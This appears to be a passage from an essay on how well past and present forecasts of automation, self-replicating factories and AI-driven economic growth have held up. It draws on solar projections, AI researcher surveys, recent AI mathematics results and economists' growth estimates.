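For ninety years, the main answer to fears of mass unemployment has been new demand for labour. That demand depends on there being work that machines cannot do, or that people can do more cheaply. Under full automation, machines could do all work and might do all of it more cheaply than people, so the growth of employment since 1930 is only weak evidence about what would happen in such an economy.

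Slow adoption would probably also matter less for self-replicating factories. Shops had to decide whether to replace their cashiers, but the owner of a self-replicating factory could use the machines it makes without waiting for other businesses to buy them. The owner would still depend on outsiders for permits and for parts the factory can't make.

Predictions of rapid automation have most often failed because people misjudged what machines could do, and that risk applies fully to self-replicating factories. Most of these failures involved physical work, and engineers usually made the mistake of treating a successful demonstration as nearly the same as reliable production. GM's robots could paint a car, and Tesla's could install most parts. But if one step in fifty needs a person, the factory needs a person on hand, and each copy of the factory needs another. High costs would also slow the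 copying by lengthening the payback time.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have also been badly wrong in the other direction. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2030, a doubling about every eight years from the 40 gigawatts in use in 2010. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had nearly eight times as much by 2024. The agency says that its scenarios show the consequences of existing policies and are not forecasts, but governments and investors widely used them as forecasts. The main mistake was to assume that yearly installations would barely grow, although panels became cheaper each time production doubled. Someone who assumed that yearly construction of self-replicating factories would barely grow would make the same mistake.

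AI researchers have underestimated progress on some tasks and overestimated it on others. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked several hundred of them when machines would be able to do various tasks, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their answers with what happened later. The researchers expected AI to write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but robots still could not when the article was published. Compared with these forecasts, housework has lagged behind office work, which gives some reason to doubt that robots will run factories soon after computers can run offices.

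The largest surprise came in mathematics. The median researcher in the same survey expected that AI would not routinely prove theorems fit for the best journals until about 2060. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, found with the company's AI model Claude. A computer checked every step, and the people who maintain the checking software certified the proof the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Simon and Newell's forecast of an important new theorem from a computer by 1967 was about six decades too early, and the 2016 researchers' forecast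 was about three decades too late.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits to misjudging people who built their careers on the importance of AI a decade ago. Their choice seemed a bad bet at the time, but it turned out far better than Matthews had imagined. This account covers only a few people who succeeded, though many accounts of failed predictions are just as narrow.

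### What a list of failures can prove

Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember bold, wrong ones such as Simon's and forget cautious ones that came true, such as the 1966 commission's. Without a full list of forecasts, nobody can calculate how often such predictions fail. Muehlhauser (2016) studied whether past excitement about AI should make people discount present forecasts, and concluded that writers often exaggerate how widespread the early optimism was.

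Old forecasts are also hard to score fairly. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for lessons in forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much, because many were too vague to judge and the facts needed to check the precise ones were often missing. In a simpler test for Cold Takes, researchers scored the technological predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right roughly half the time, and Heinlein did much worse. This is a better record than a list of famous blunders would suggest, but the percentages mean little by themselves because predictions differ so much in difficulty.

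Short-range forecasts are easier to check. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports on 34 settled questions answered by a mix of experienced forecasters and AI safety experts. It found no evidence that the forecasts were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. But 34 questions are too few to detect anything except a large bias, and forecasting next year's AI test scores is a different task from forecasting when factories will need no people.

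A list of failed forecasts also cannot show whether full automation will ever happen. If machines were first able to do all work in 2040, every forecast of an earlier date would be wrong, and the list in 2026 would be as long as if full automation were never going to happen. The list does make confident short deadlines less credible, especially when a company that needs investors sets them. It also helps identify mistakes in new forecasts, because any that repeat Wiener's or GM's reasoning are open to the same objections.

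### Forecasts made now

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed several tests of whether economies were approaching an explosion in growth. According to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, productivity growth was not speeding up, the price of machines relative to wages was not falling at an accelerating rate, and the stock of capital was not rising quickly compared with output. In the only two positive tests, capital's share of income and the share of software and other information goods in the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that Nordhaus put an explosion many decades away. Like growth statistics, these tests would probably miss a self-replicating sector in its first years.

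Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is now mostly of historical interest. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and would be profitable to use in 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Saving about 14 percent of the cost of those tasks would raise productivity by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percent a year. He took the cost savings figure from experiments with early chatbots and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision.

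Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but it cannot describe full automation because it leaves out the growth that comes from machines building more machines. Applied to every task in the economy, it would give a one-time productivity gain of about 14 percent.

Surveys of economists also give low figures. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy cites a survey in which experts expected output per person to grow 2.1 percent a year on average until 2100. All of them thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth would stay below 5 percent. The survey had no questions about AI or explosive growth. At the time, Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be raising world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year by 2050. Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and thought stagnation plausible too.

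In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car had, and to assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030. In 2026 the institute asked economists what would happen if AI outperformed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected that the American economy would then grow by roughly 3 to 4 percent a year, and that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 percent to about 55 percent by 2050.

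AI researchers' forecasts of full automation depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together. A year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Because these forecasts shift by decades within a year or with a change of wording, their dates should carry little weight.

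In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

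Mathematics may be a poor guide to factory work, however. A computer can check a proof quickly and at almost no risk, so an AI system can make millions of attempts. A robot that drops a part has to pick it up again, and nobody knows whether a new plant works until it is built. Patel's argument is stronger for AI research, where much of the work is also done on computers. AI that improved quickly might then help design better robots.

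Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Explosive growth from AI automation*, was more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI would speed up its own improvement until it was better than any human expert. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil's review had found that full automation could plausibly produce explosive growth, so Erdil and Patel disagree mostly about dates.

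Erdil and most economists disagree largely about whether full automation will happen at all. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 30 percent a year with full automation and 2 percent without it. If she gives full automation a 20 percent chance by some date, her median forecast is 2 percent, though her average is 7.6 percent. If she raises the chance to 60 percent, her median jumps to 30 percent, even though her view of how the economy works is the same. Surveys that report medians can therefore make a moderate disagreement about AI look like a complete disagreement about economics.

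This explains only part of the gap, because the economists in the 2026 survey still expected growth of only 3 to 4 percent when they assumed rapid progress. Part of the reason may be the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe, since machines could outperform people at most tasks without being able to do all of them. The rest is disagreement about how fast factories, power stations and mines could multiply once machines could run them.
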